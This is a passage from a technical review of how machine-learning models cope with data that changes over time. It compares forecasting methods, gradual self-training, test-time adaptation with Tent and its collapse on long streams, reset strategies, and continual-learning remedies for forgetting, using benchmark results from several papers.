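| ERM | 81.0% | 56.5% | 39.9% |
| MLDG | 87.9% | 66.1% | 45.6% |
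| CIDA | 87.0% | 73.5% | 48.1% |
| EAML | 88.6% | 72.2% | 49.9% |
| GI | 89.6% | 73.6% | 52.4% |
| LSSAE | 88.9% | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| DDA | 92.3% | 77.0% | 55.8% |

Gradient interpolation (GI) trains a network whose decision boundary changes smoothly with time. DDA beat the adaptation methods CIDA and EAML, even though they had the advantage of unlabelled target images.

DDA was more accurate than ERM by 11 points one step ahead, 21 points two steps ahead and 16 points three steps ahead. But its accuracy still fell by 36.5 points between the first target and the third, almost as much as ERM's, which fell by 41.1. A model that had learned to rotate digits would have lost very little, so DDA seems to have learned something useful about the next step but not the rotation rule itself.

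The table also lacks a model trained on the 75-degree digits alone, the comparison that mattered most in the disc example. Yu and colleagues include a model trained only on the last source domain in a smaller version of the test, with four source domains 15 degrees apart and the next domain as the target. Pooled training had an error of 18.6% and last-domain training 17.2%. Fine-tuning one network on each domain in turn, ending with the most recent, reduced the error to 10.1%, close to LSSAE's 9.8%. FreKoo++ had the lowest error, 5.5%. Fine-tuning therefore achieved about two thirds of FreKoo++'s improvement over pooled training without any forecast.

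In another version, with irregular dates, the digits turn 18 degrees per unit of time, and training covers roughly the first 35 of 50 units. A full turn takes 20 units, so every test angle has already occurred in training. Pooled training had an error of 6.6%, against 3.8% for FreKoo++ and 74.2% for last-domain training. This version tests whether a learner can handle a cycle, and a pooled model can do fairly well because one network can learn to read digits at most angles. The results give little evidence about performance on angles that the learner has never seen.

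ERM can even beat GI and LSSAE on rotated digits. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies over future domains of 92.1% for ERM, 91.0% for GI and 90.4% for LSSAE.

### Results on real data

The next table compares FreKoo++ with three simple baselines on the nine real-data benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used. Lower scores are better except for flu risk, which is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. MAE is mean absolute error.

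| Task | Pooled | Last domain | Fine-tuned in order | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu risk from tweets (AUC) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Gender from yearbook photos (error) | 8.6% | 11.3% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Cyclone wind strength (MAE) | 18.7 | 22.3 | 19.9 | 16.0 |
| House prices, monthly domains (MAE) | 19.9 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| News article popularity (error) | 33.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 31.1% |
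| Shuttle flight status (error) | 0.77% | 0.91% | 0.83% | 0.19% |
| Electricity demand (error) | 23.0% | 25.8% | 27.3% | 10.1% |
| House prices, yearly domains (MAE) | 11.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Appliance energy use (MAE) | 10.2 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 3.9 |

FreKoo++ beat all three baselines on every task, and on electricity demand and appliance energy it more than halved their errors. These are the strongest results for forecasting on real data. Training on only the last domain was worse than pooling on six of the nine tasks, which fits the trade-off between statistical error and drift error.

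The gain depends heavily on the benchmark. On house prices from 2013 to 2019, FreKoo++ led pooled training by 11.1 with monthly domains but by only 1.7 with yearly ones. On news popularity, where Yu and colleagues describe the drift as slight, it led by 2.7 points, and several other dedicated methods had higher error than pooling: LSSAE (38.8%), DRAIN (38.3%), GI (36.4%) and EvoS, Xie and colleagues' method (35.4%). Methods built to find a trend can apparently perform worse than pooling when the trend is weak.

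The last five tasks in the table each have a single target domain, such as one fortnight of electricity demand. Any extrapolator would do well on that task if the trend happened to last one more fortnight. Yu and colleagues averaged five runs with different random seeds, which reduces the noise from training, but every run was tested on the same target domain. The first four tasks have between 12 and 22 future domains, so good results on them are less likely to be due to chance.

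These methods tend to gain more over ERM on synthetic rotations than on real data. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, DDA beat ERM by more than 40 points on each of two synthetic datasets with regular change, but by only 1.7 to 5.5 points on four real ones. On one of the real datasets, from fixed traffic cameras, DDA scored 98.3% and GI 98.2%. DPNets gained 31 points over ERM on a steadily turning boundary but less than one point on both portraits and forest cover. Satellite images were an exception, with DPNets scoring 66.8% and ERM 54.6%.

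Liu, Miller and colleagues' larger tests are less favourable. On CLEAR-100, a photo benchmark with 100 classes, ERM's accuracy on the next domain was 63.9%, GI's 51.9% and LSSAE's 39.8%. ERM also led both by more than ten points on satellite images. It came last on yearbook photos from the Wild-Time benchmark, with 89.3% against 97.4% for GI and 93.9% for LSSAE. ERM may have led on CLEAR-100 because there was little drift, as its accuracy barely fell over later domains. That doesn't explain its lead on satellite images, where its accuracy fell by more than 20 points in the worst domain.

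Their own method, TEA, makes a more cautious forecast. It trains a base model on all the source domains, fine-tunes a copy for each one, and predicts where the next copy would lie along the main directions of change. It then averages the existing copies, giving more weight to those nearest the predicted position, so the final parameters stay within the range of the existing copies. TEA scored 67.4% on CLEAR-100. DiWA, which averages models without using time, scored 65.6%, so about half of TEA's gain over ERM may have come from averaging alone.

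### Forecasts against the latest model

If an organisation already updates its model, a forecast is useful only if it performs better than the latest update. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) made this comparison on language modelling, news summaries, news tags, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photos. They trained each period's model starting from the previous period's parameters, then tried to improve on the latest parameters for later periods without using data from those periods.

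They averaged past models, shrank the latest parameters towards zero, and extended the line through two recent models:

θ̃ = θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_{t−Δ}) / Δ,

where Δ is the time between the two models and α sets how far to go. No method consistently beat the latest model. Shrinking was the only one that consistently avoided making it worse. When Madaan and colleagues looked for the best α in hindsight, it was sometimes negative, which means that a step back towards the older model would have worked better than a step forward.

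They give several reasons why parameters are hard to forecast. Different parameters can produce exactly the same function; for example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change a network's output. Models for two years can therefore lie far apart even if they behave almost identically, and a line between them may pass through parameters that work badly. Ten years of annual data also provide only ten models to learn from, each with millions of parameters.

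These results do not directly contradict those of FreKoo++. Madaan and colleagues tested simple averages and straight lines on models with 70 million to 770 million parameters, and judged more flexible forecasters impractical at that scale. FreKoo++ forecasts much smaller networks and trains them together with the forecaster, which may make their parameters change more smoothly over time. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reduces the computation needed for large pretrained models by forecasting only a small core of the parameters, but this does not make future changes more regular.

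## Can a model adapt to a stream without labels, and for how long?

A forecasting method has to produce its model before the next domain begins. Once the domain has begun, a model can learn from the domain's unlabelled inputs by treating its own predictions as labels. The order of the domains then also affects whether those predictions are accurate enough to learn from.

### Self-training in small steps

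Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled data from a source domain but only unlabelled data from the target and the domains in between. Their method, gradual self-training, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source domain.
2. Use it to label the examples in the next domain.
3. Train a new classifier on these guesses, which researchers call pseudo-labels.
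4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each new classifier until it reaches the target.

Suppose the roadside classifier uses only the brightness of an image. At first, bare roads have a brightness of 60 and snowy roads 100, so its threshold is halfway between them, at 80. Both values then fall by 15 a month. In the first month, bare roads measure 45 and snowy roads 85. The old threshold still labels every image correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to 65. In the second month the values are 30 and 70, and the new threshold also labels every image correctly. A classifier that was not retrained in the first month would still have its threshold at 80. It would label every road bare, and retraining on those labels could not correct it.

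Small steps work here because of the margin, the distance between the threshold and the nearest images. The margin is 20, so a shift of 15 carries no image across the threshold. Retraining then centres the threshold and restores the margin before the next shift.

The method also needs regularisation and firm labels. Any threshold between 45 and 85, including the old one, fits the first month's pseudo-labels, so Kumar and colleagues use regularisation to steer training towards the middle. In their theory, it limits the size of the classifier's weights, which favours wide margins. They train on firm labels ("snowy") rather than probabilities ("70% snowy") because a classifier already reproduces its own probabilities perfectly, so training on them would change nothing. In one experiment on rotated digits, the method scored 83.8% with both ingredients, 45.8% without explicit regularisation and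 44.1% with probabilities as labels.

### How errors grow with the number of steps

Real classifiers start with some errors and pass them on. For linear classifiers, Kumar and colleagues prove that one round of self-training can multiply the loss by at most

β = 2 / (1 − ρR),

apart from terms for limited data and for domains that no classifier fits perfectly. Here ρ is the furthest that any example moves in one step, and 1/R is the margin. The proof requires ρ to be smaller than the margin and the frequency of each label to stay the same. After T steps the loss is at most about

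β^{T+1} (α₀ + C/√n),

where α₀ is the loss on the source domain, n is the number of unlabelled examples per domain, and C depends on the data and, very weakly, on T. Since β is never below 2, a classifier with a starting loss of 1% and unlimited data has a bound above 1 after six steps. The loss itself cannot exceed 1, so the bound then says nothing. Kumar and colleagues also construct sequences on which the loss really does grow exponentially, doubling every two domains until it reaches one half.

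Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential with a sum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the target loss is

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where ε₀ is the source loss and Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains. TΔ is therefore the length of the path from source to target. More steps along the same path increase the sampling error T/√n but also give the learner more data in total, which lowers the last term. Wang, Li and Zhao conclude that there is a best number of steps. In their experiments on four datasets, the target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), which uses a different method, found that the benefit of extra domains levelled off instead of reversing.

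The newer bound does not show that adapting is better than leaving the model alone. A lemma in Wang, Li and Zhao's paper shows that any fixed classifier's loss changes between two domains by at most an amount proportional to the distance between them. The source and target are at most TΔ apart, so the unadapted source classifier also satisfies a bound of the form ε₀ + TΔ, without the sampling terms. The older bound does show that adapting can be better. If the classes are separable, data are unlimited and the first classifier makes no errors, gradual self-training keeps the loss at zero indefinitely, while the unadapted classifier can misclassify every example after two steps.

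### The value of the order

The experiments support gradual adaptation more strongly. In Kumar and colleagues' version of Rotating MNIST, the labelled digits are rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and the target digits by 55 to 60. In Portraits, the task is to predict a student's gender from an American high-school yearbook photo. The labelled photos date from 1905 to 1935 and the target photos from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabelled photos in between.

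| Method | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, unadapted | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The results in the last two rows come from the same unlabelled images and differ only in whether the learner takes them in order. On the rotated digits, taking them in order added 50 points. A learner that treated the domains as exchangeable would miss this gain because it would ignore their order.

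The kind of change matters as well as its pace. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the same source and target but made each intermediate domain a mixture of the two, adding 5% more of the target digits each time. Neighbouring domains were again very similar as distributions, but no digit was rotated by an intermediate angle such as 30 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, almost the same as adapting directly to the target. In Gama and colleagues' terms, the method suits incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states, but not a period in which two conditions alternate until one takes over.

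### Tent and the minimisation of entropy

Gradual self-training retrains on a whole domain at a time. A deployed model may have to label each small batch at once, without knowing when one domain gives way to another. Tent, a method from 2021 on which much later work builds, updates the model after every batch:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled images, often 64. Rescale the network's internal signals with the mean and variance of this batch, in place of the values stored during training.
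2. Output the predictions, which consist of a probability p_{i,c} for each image i and class c.
3. Compute the average entropy of the B predictions in the batch, ℒ = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σ_c p_{i,c} log p_{i,c}.
4. Take one gradient step that lowers ℒ. Change only the learned scale and shift that follow each rescaling, and leave all other weights alone.
5. Keep the new values for the next batch.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. A prediction of 60% snowy and 40% bare has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Tent pushes the model from the first prediction towards the second, whether or not there is snow on the road. This helps if the model's leading guesses are mostly right.

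Adapting without labels usually improves accuracy on short tests. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photos in ten classes with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. Each of the 75 combinations started with a fresh copy of the model. Tent raised accuracy over the unadapted model by 13.3 percentage points on average, and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest severity.

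Most of this gain came from step 1, since rescaling alone, with no gradient steps, gained 12.2 points. Rescaling uses only the current batch's mean and variance, so an error on one batch cannot affect the next. The gradient steps added about one point on average, and they are the part of Tent that can accumulate errors.

Even over one short run, Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, and rescaling alone lowered it in seven. Most of these conditions were slight changes in brightness, contrast or fog, on which the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate.

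### Collapse

Average entropy is zero when the model is completely confident about every image. A perfect classifier could achieve that, but so could one that confidently calls every road snowy, and the loss in step 3 is the same for both. A model that trains on its own confident mistakes can therefore drift towards giving every image the same label. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the same model left unadapted. Collapse differs from loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning even from correct labels.

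Collapse is hard to notice without labels. St-Aubin and Shelhamer (2026), in *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that a failing model's confidence keeps rising while its accuracy falls. Its predictions also concentrate on a few classes, which is a better warning sign. Press and colleagues found that the adapted weights grow too, but the model has already collapsed by the time they are very large.

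Two later methods add safeguards. CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues introduced with continual test-time adaptation, uses two copies of the network. A "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over altered versions of each image, and at every step it restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values. EATA keeps Tent's entropy loss but skips images that have uncertain predictions or resemble those it has already used. It also penalises movement away from the original weights. ETA is EATA without this penalty.

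### A test of 7.5 million images

Until 2023, the longest common test of such methods used ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photos in 1,000 classes. It joined all 15 kinds of damage, each at its highest severity, into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues identified three weaknesses in this test. The stream was too short to show whether a declining method would level off or collapse. Its difficulty changed sharply between kinds of damage, which obscured the effect of adaptation. The changes were also all abrupt, whereas real changes can be gradual, as when dust builds up on a camera.

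Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions, has 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. During a run, one fades in small steps while the other grows, and then a third begins to replace the second. Press and colleagues first measured an ordinary pretrained network's accuracy on each combination, using more than 463 million damaged images. They then chose sequences of combinations that kept this accuracy nearly constant, at about 34% on the easy split, 17% on the medium split and 2% on the hard split. Harder images alone therefore don't explain a fall in a method's accuracy during a run. Each split has nine runs, covering three orders of damage at three speeds of change.

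The table gives average accuracies for the same network, a ResNet-50, on the older stream and the new splits.

| Method | Older stream | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Rescaling only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
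| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The older stream had already revealed Tent's failure, but not those of other methods. CoTTA and ETA finished far above the unadapted model there, and ETA showed no sign of decline. On the longer benchmark, CoTTA collapsed on all three splits and ETA on two. EATA held up with this network but not with a vision transformer, a different type of image network. With that network, it beat the unadapted model on the older stream by 44.4% to 40.1% but lost to it on the medium split by 38.5% to 42.0%.

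RDumb, in the last row, is the simplest safeguard. It runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, regardless of the model's state. It beat EATA by only 1.1 points on the easy split, but by nearly 12 points with the vision transformer on the medium split, where it scored 50.2%.

Frequent resets reduce accuracy only slightly because ETA learns quickly. It reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 steps, or 12,500 images, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The exact reset interval was not critical. On separate data, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

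### Short streams and long ones

In an August 2026 study, Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran Tent, EATA and rescaling alone on a continuous stream without resets, and none of them collapsed. Tent improved slightly when a kind of damage returned, from 74.4% to 76.4% on one type of noise. But their stream had only 256 batches, while a full run of Continually Changing Corruptions has about 117,000 at 64 images per batch. RDumb would have been only about a quarter of the way to its first reset when their stream ended.

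Their result for EATA is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. In their version, so few useful images passed the filter that EATA's accuracy differed from that of rescaling alone by an average of only 0.09 points. EATA had little opportunity to collapse because it barely changed its weights.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tested a longer stream on the same dataset, repeating the sequence of 15 kinds of damage 20 times, for a total of three million images. Tent averaged 20.1% with batches of 64, while the unadapted model scored 56.5%, the same as in Guha Majumdar and Saha's study at that severity. Rescaling alone scored 79.1%. Different settings may explain part of the contrast between the two studies, but Guha Majumdar and Saha list longer streams among the conditions they did not test.

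The number of updates matters more here than elapsed time, so a method that is safe for years on a slow camera could fail within hours on a fast one. A roadside camera that takes one image every three minutes would need 133 days to fill 1,000 batches of 64, and nearly 43 years to produce 7.5 million images. A video camera recording 30 frames a second would produce 7.5 million images in under three days.

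### Why a moving teacher fails

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* shows why CoTTA's averaged teacher, which is meant to keep the student stable, only delays instability. At each step, the teacher keeps a share β of its old weights and takes the rest from the student. After n steps, the original weights make up βⁿ of the teacher. With the usual β = 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, so the labels it produces for the next student contain their errors.

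The paper's remedy is to set β = 1, so that the teacher never changes. The student still learns something, because it has to match the teacher across altered versions of the images. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, this raised the accuracy of AdaContrast, another teacher-student method, from 18.8% to 40.4%. But a fixed teacher also limits a student that is doing well. On the same stream, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, still well above the unadapted model's 18.0%. On Continually Changing Corruptions, where CoTTA had collapsed to 8.3%, it raised accuracy to 26.3%.

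### Resets triggered by the model's behaviour

Resetting the model on a fixed schedule can discard useful learning while the model is still working well, or leave a failing model in use for hundreds of steps. Later methods try to reset only when the model is failing, which requires detecting failure without labels.

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, uses a sudden change in the model's uncertainty. The method tracks the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H, and resets the model when

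|H − μ| / σ > k,

with k = 2.5 as the best setting. A second version measures how far the predicted class probabilities have moved from their recent values. On the medium split, RDumb averaged 41.6% and the entropy version 44.2%. The gain was 5.7 points when the damage changed fastest and 0.5 when it changed slowest. Mishra's paper gives the improvement as 2–3 points in one place and 3–5 in another, but the averages support only the lower range. "Soft" resets, which move the weights part of the way back, averaged 41.7%, so they gained almost nothing. Each run had one million images, less than a seventh of the benchmark's full length.

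This alarm responds to any sharp change, including a harmless one. If fog descends on the road and the model becomes less certain, it resets even if its adaptation was sound. Adaptive and Selective Reset, which Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced in March 2026, looks for a symptom of collapse itself. (Its abbreviation, ASR, also stands for Adaptive Shrink-Restore, a different method from December 2024.) For each batch, it averages the network's raw outputs over the images, converts them into class probabilities p̂_c, and computes their concentration:

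C = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c.

C is highest when the model predicts the same class for the whole batch. The method resets when C rises above its moving average, so a stream that naturally contains mostly bare roads does not trigger constant resets. On the hard split, the correlation between this kind of concentration and falling accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

The method also limits which layers it resets. Wrong labels tend to damage the layers nearest the output first, so the method starts with those and resets more layers the further C rises above its average. A further penalty pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier domains back towards their accumulated values.

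Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to ROID, an adaptation method from 2024 that keeps mixing the original weights into the adapted ones.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, Adaptive and Selective Reset | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The paper reports a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard split, which is a relative gain equal to 6.8 percentage points. Scheduled resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the two easier splits, where ROID was not collapsing. When Lim and colleagues varied the length of each phase at random, scheduled resets also lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard split, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while their own method scored 21.6%.

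Both the timing and the scope of the resets helped. In one set of runs, the full method averaged 38.3% over the three splits, compared with 35.9% when resets followed a fixed schedule and 35.4% when every reset restored the whole network. However, Lim and colleagues chose the method's settings using part of a held-out run from the hard split, which an operator without labels could not do.

A badly chosen reset trigger can miss a large drop in accuracy. SAR, another adaptation method, resets when its average entropy falls below 0.2. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports that SAR's accuracy fell to 13.9% on one kind of distortion without triggering a reset. The paper replaced the entropy threshold with a check that regularly reclassifies a stored set of examples, balanced across the predicted classes. The new check triggered one reset, and accuracy recovered by seven points. On a continuous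 stream, SAR with this check reset three times and scored above 35.9%, while RDumb reset eleven times and scored 28.6%. The two methods also update their weights differently, so the resets may not explain the whole gap.

St-Aubin and Shelhamer make resets less disruptive by running two networks, one large and one small. For every 256 images, they estimate each network's reliability from how confident and how varied its predictions are, and give the more reliable one more influence. When one collapses, they restore its original weights while the other keeps adapting. On a continual version of ImageNet-C, this method matched or beat scheduled resets in every setting they tried. Part of the benefit doesn't depend on adapting the large network. Without any gradient updates, the pair scored 46.1%, compared with 40.4% for the large network alone.

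### The frozen model as an anchor

A full reset returns the system to the model its developers trained once, before deployment, so RDumb is a series of short adaptations that all begin from the same one-shot model. Each reset discards everything learned since the last one, including errors, so nothing learned at step 900 affects step 1,100. Besbes and colleagues' online learner also restarts at intervals, and it has a guarantee of sublinear dynamic regret when the losses change slowly enough. That guarantee does not apply to RDumb, because it relies on feedback about the losses, which RDumb lacks without labels.

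Lim and colleagues measured how much learning the resets discard by repeating four kinds of severe damage 20 times. With a reset every 1,000 steps, ROID's accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With no resets it rose from 35.3% to 38.0%, and with Adaptive and Selective Reset from 35.7% to 43.0%. Partial resets evidently let some learning accumulate. For a camera that sees winter every year, keeping that learning may matter more than a point or two of average accuracy over a single year.

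An anchor is also only as good as the original model. On the hard split, the unadapted ResNet-50 has an accuracy of about 1.3%, yet methods that penalise distance from the original weights pull towards it as strongly as on the easy split. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls this "blind anchoring". Its method weakens the pull when the original model's predictions are close to uniform. Combined with Adaptive and Selective Reset, it slightly lowered the error on the hard split, from 84.6% to 83.8%. The method cannot help when the original model is confidently wrong, because it measures only uncertainty.

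In the same paper, resets lowered the score in one case. With a vision transformer on the hard split, ROID scored 24.0% without resets, 23.5% with scheduled resets and 16.0% with Adaptive and Selective Reset. Lim and colleagues had reported the opposite order for the same type of network, with 14.3%, 25.7% and 28.1%. The newer runs had only 50,000 images each, so ROID had much less time to collapse. That may explain why it did better without resets, but it less readily explains why the adaptive resets did so badly.

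## Can a model keep old skills and still learn new domains?

A model that is never reset can improve each time a domain returns, but every update for the current domain may damage what it learned from earlier ones. A one-shot test cannot reveal this damage. In a stream, the model's accuracy on past, current and future domains can move in different directions.

Sun and colleagues used PACS to measure accuracy on each picture style before training on it, immediately afterwards, and later on. They presented the four styles in ten different orders, with labels for the first style only. The three measures, shown in the columns, come from Liu and colleagues' *DEJA VU*, which also proposed RaTP. MPM is Sun and colleagues' own method.

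| Method | Domains to come | Present domain | Past domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 65.8% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| SHOT++ | 56.0% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| RaTP | 70.6% | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| CoDAG | 72.2% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| MPM | 74.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |

SHOT++ adapts to all of a new domain's unlabelled images together. It beat Tent by 5.7 points on the style it had just adapted to but trailed it by 9.8 points on styles it had not yet seen. If a developer tested only one of these, their choice of method would depend on which one.

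### When forgetting is costly

Suppose the roadside camera has six months of summer and six of winter. One classifier forgets each season during the other, so it is 60% accurate in the first month of a season, while it relearns, and 95% accurate in the remaining five. A second classifier retains both seasons but fits neither quite as well, and is 93% accurate all year. The first averages 89.2% over the year, so forgetting leaves it nearly four points less accurate than the second.

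Now suppose a new lens permanently changes the images. Both classifiers are 60% accurate in the first month. After that, forgetting helps slightly. The classifier that forgets is 95% accurate, while the other is 93% accurate because it is still partly fitted to images from the old lens.

With these numbers, remembering gains 33 points in the first month after a season returns and loses 2 points in each later month, so it helps overall only if seasons last about 17 months or less.

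### Three remedies for forgetting

When a network trained on summer images is then trained only on winter ones, its loss no longer includes errors on summer images. Gradient descent changes any weight if doing so lowers the winter loss, even if the summer predictions depend on that weight. The resulting drop in accuracy on earlier domains is called catastrophic forgetting, and it has three main remedies.

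Replay stores a small sample of past examples and mixes them into later training. A second remedy penalises changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, adds a term of the form

λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

to the loss, where θᵢ\* is a weight's value after the previous domain, Fᵢ estimates how strongly earlier predictions depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third remedy gives each domain its own module, a set of parameters that later training leaves alone.

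All three aim to protect past domains, but they differ in how much they help with unseen ones. In *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2026) trained models on one domain after another, then tested them on a domain absent from training. Their six datasets cover rotated digits, two sets of damaged photos, defects in silicon wafers, forest types and tissue images from different hospitals. Plain fine-tuning in sequence averaged 50.4%. The penalty methods EWC and SI reached 52.0% and 52.9%. ER-ACE, a replay method, reached 62.8%, the best of the 13 continual-learning baselines.

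This is probably because a penalty protects what the network learned from each domain separately, while replay mixes several domains in the same batch. Training with replay is therefore more like pooled ERM, the baseline that was hard to beat in the one-shot setting.

### Replay with invariant features

Janetzky and colleagues added invariant learning to replay. Their objective has three parts:

ℒ_replay + λP + βA.

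ℒ_replay is the average loss on current and stored examples. In the version based on CORAL, P is CORAL's alignment penalty. The term A penalises a past domain's feature mean and covariance for moving away from the values recorded when training on that domain ended. Without A, a small stored sample could come to represent its domain badly as the network changes.

The CORAL version averaged 64.7%. A good replay method gained 12.4 points over fine-tuning, and invariance added another 1.9, though this extra gain varied by dataset. The CORAL version led ER-ACE by 7.5 points on forest types and 5.3 on rotated digits, but trailed it by 4.0 on one set of damaged photos. Of the five new methods, the two that compare gradients instead of features averaged less than ER-ACE. The new methods' advantage over replay baselines grew to about four points when the store shrank to a half or a quarter of its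 original 1,000 or 5,000 examples.

Stored examples were essential. On three of the datasets, simpler versions that kept only summary statistics of past domains gained at most 3.5 points over fine-tuning, while ER-ACE gained 19.4. On the five datasets that allow the comparison, the CORAL version, which learned the domains in sequence, still scored about five points lower than a method that had all the source domains at once.

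### EvoS and the next domain in time

If the road authority has to delete its old images, it cannot use replay. EvoS, Xie and colleagues' method for this case, keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each past domain's features. For each new domain, it does the following:

1. Predict the domain's feature mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ from the stored records. Attention networks look for patterns over windows of one, two and three consecutive domains.
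2. Standardise each feature vector f as z = (f − μ̂)/σ̂, so that the classifier receives features with roughly the same distribution in every domain.
3. Draw artificial features from the stored distributions, and train the featuriser until a second network cannot tell them from current ones. They stand in for the missing data.
4. Add the new mean and standard deviation to the store.

EvoS forecasts further ahead by treating each forecast as a record and predicting the next one from it. Standardising can correct drift in the features, but not pure concept drift.

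The table gives average accuracies over the next three to seven domains. Only the pooled model had all the past data.

| Data | Pooled | Fine-tuned in order | EWC | A-GEM | EvoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 88.5% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Rotated digits | 92.1% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| Satellite images | 59.8% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 47.6% | 54.6% |
| News headlines | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
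| Academic papers | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.8% | 48.9% | 53.2% |

EvoS beat plain fine-tuning everywhere, but by only 0.4 to 1.0 points. Fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, matched or beat the pooled model on everything except satellite images.

A-GEM stores old examples and alters any update that would raise the loss on them. It did worse than fine-tuning on all five datasets here, but beat it by an average of eight points in Janetzky and colleagues' tests. Much of this difference probably comes from which domains the models are tested on. Xie and colleagues always test on the domains that come next in time, so the latest data are the most useful and old data make the model worse. A new hospital or an unfamiliar forest does not continue a trend, so a model benefits more from retaining what it learned from a wide range of domains.

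### Separate parameters for each domain

An unseen domain has no module of its own, so a learner with separate modules has to choose one or blend several. MPM blends several, using one shared featuriser and a separate classifier for each domain. When a new domain arrives, the existing classifiers supply pseudo-labels, with more weight on confident predictions, and MPM trains a new classifier on those labels. To label an image, it estimates from the network's early layers how closely the image resembles each past domain, and weights the classifiers accordingly. It also keeps a small store of examples and replays them.

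MPM outperformed all nine baselines on all three aims on each dataset: PACS, digits from five sources, and part of the larger DomainNet. Separate classifiers alone raised the average score across aims and datasets from CoDAG's 78.2% to 79.3%, and the remaining components raised it to 80.3%. This lead is small compared with how much accuracy varied with circumstances. On PACS, accuracy on future domains had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. On each dataset, MPM was also about 15 points less accurate on a domain before adapting to it than immediately afterwards.

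Choosing a single module can fail badly when each task comes from one domain. Yan and colleagues compared ten existing methods in this setting. In their digit test, a pretrained network learned the ten digits two at a time, each pair in one of four styles, and then had to recognise every digit in every style. S-Prompt, which trains a separate prompt (a short set of learned inputs to the frozen network) for each task, scored 45.7% on digits in the style of their training images and 0.4% on digits in other styles, where random guessing would score about 10%. A score so far below chance suggests that the method used style to predict the label. For example, if the training images taken from photographed house numbers, one of the four styles, showed only 2s and 3s, the method would tend to label any house-number digit a 2 or a 3. L2P, which combines prompts from a shared pool, scored 44.1% on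 digits in their training style and 31.4% on digits in other styles.

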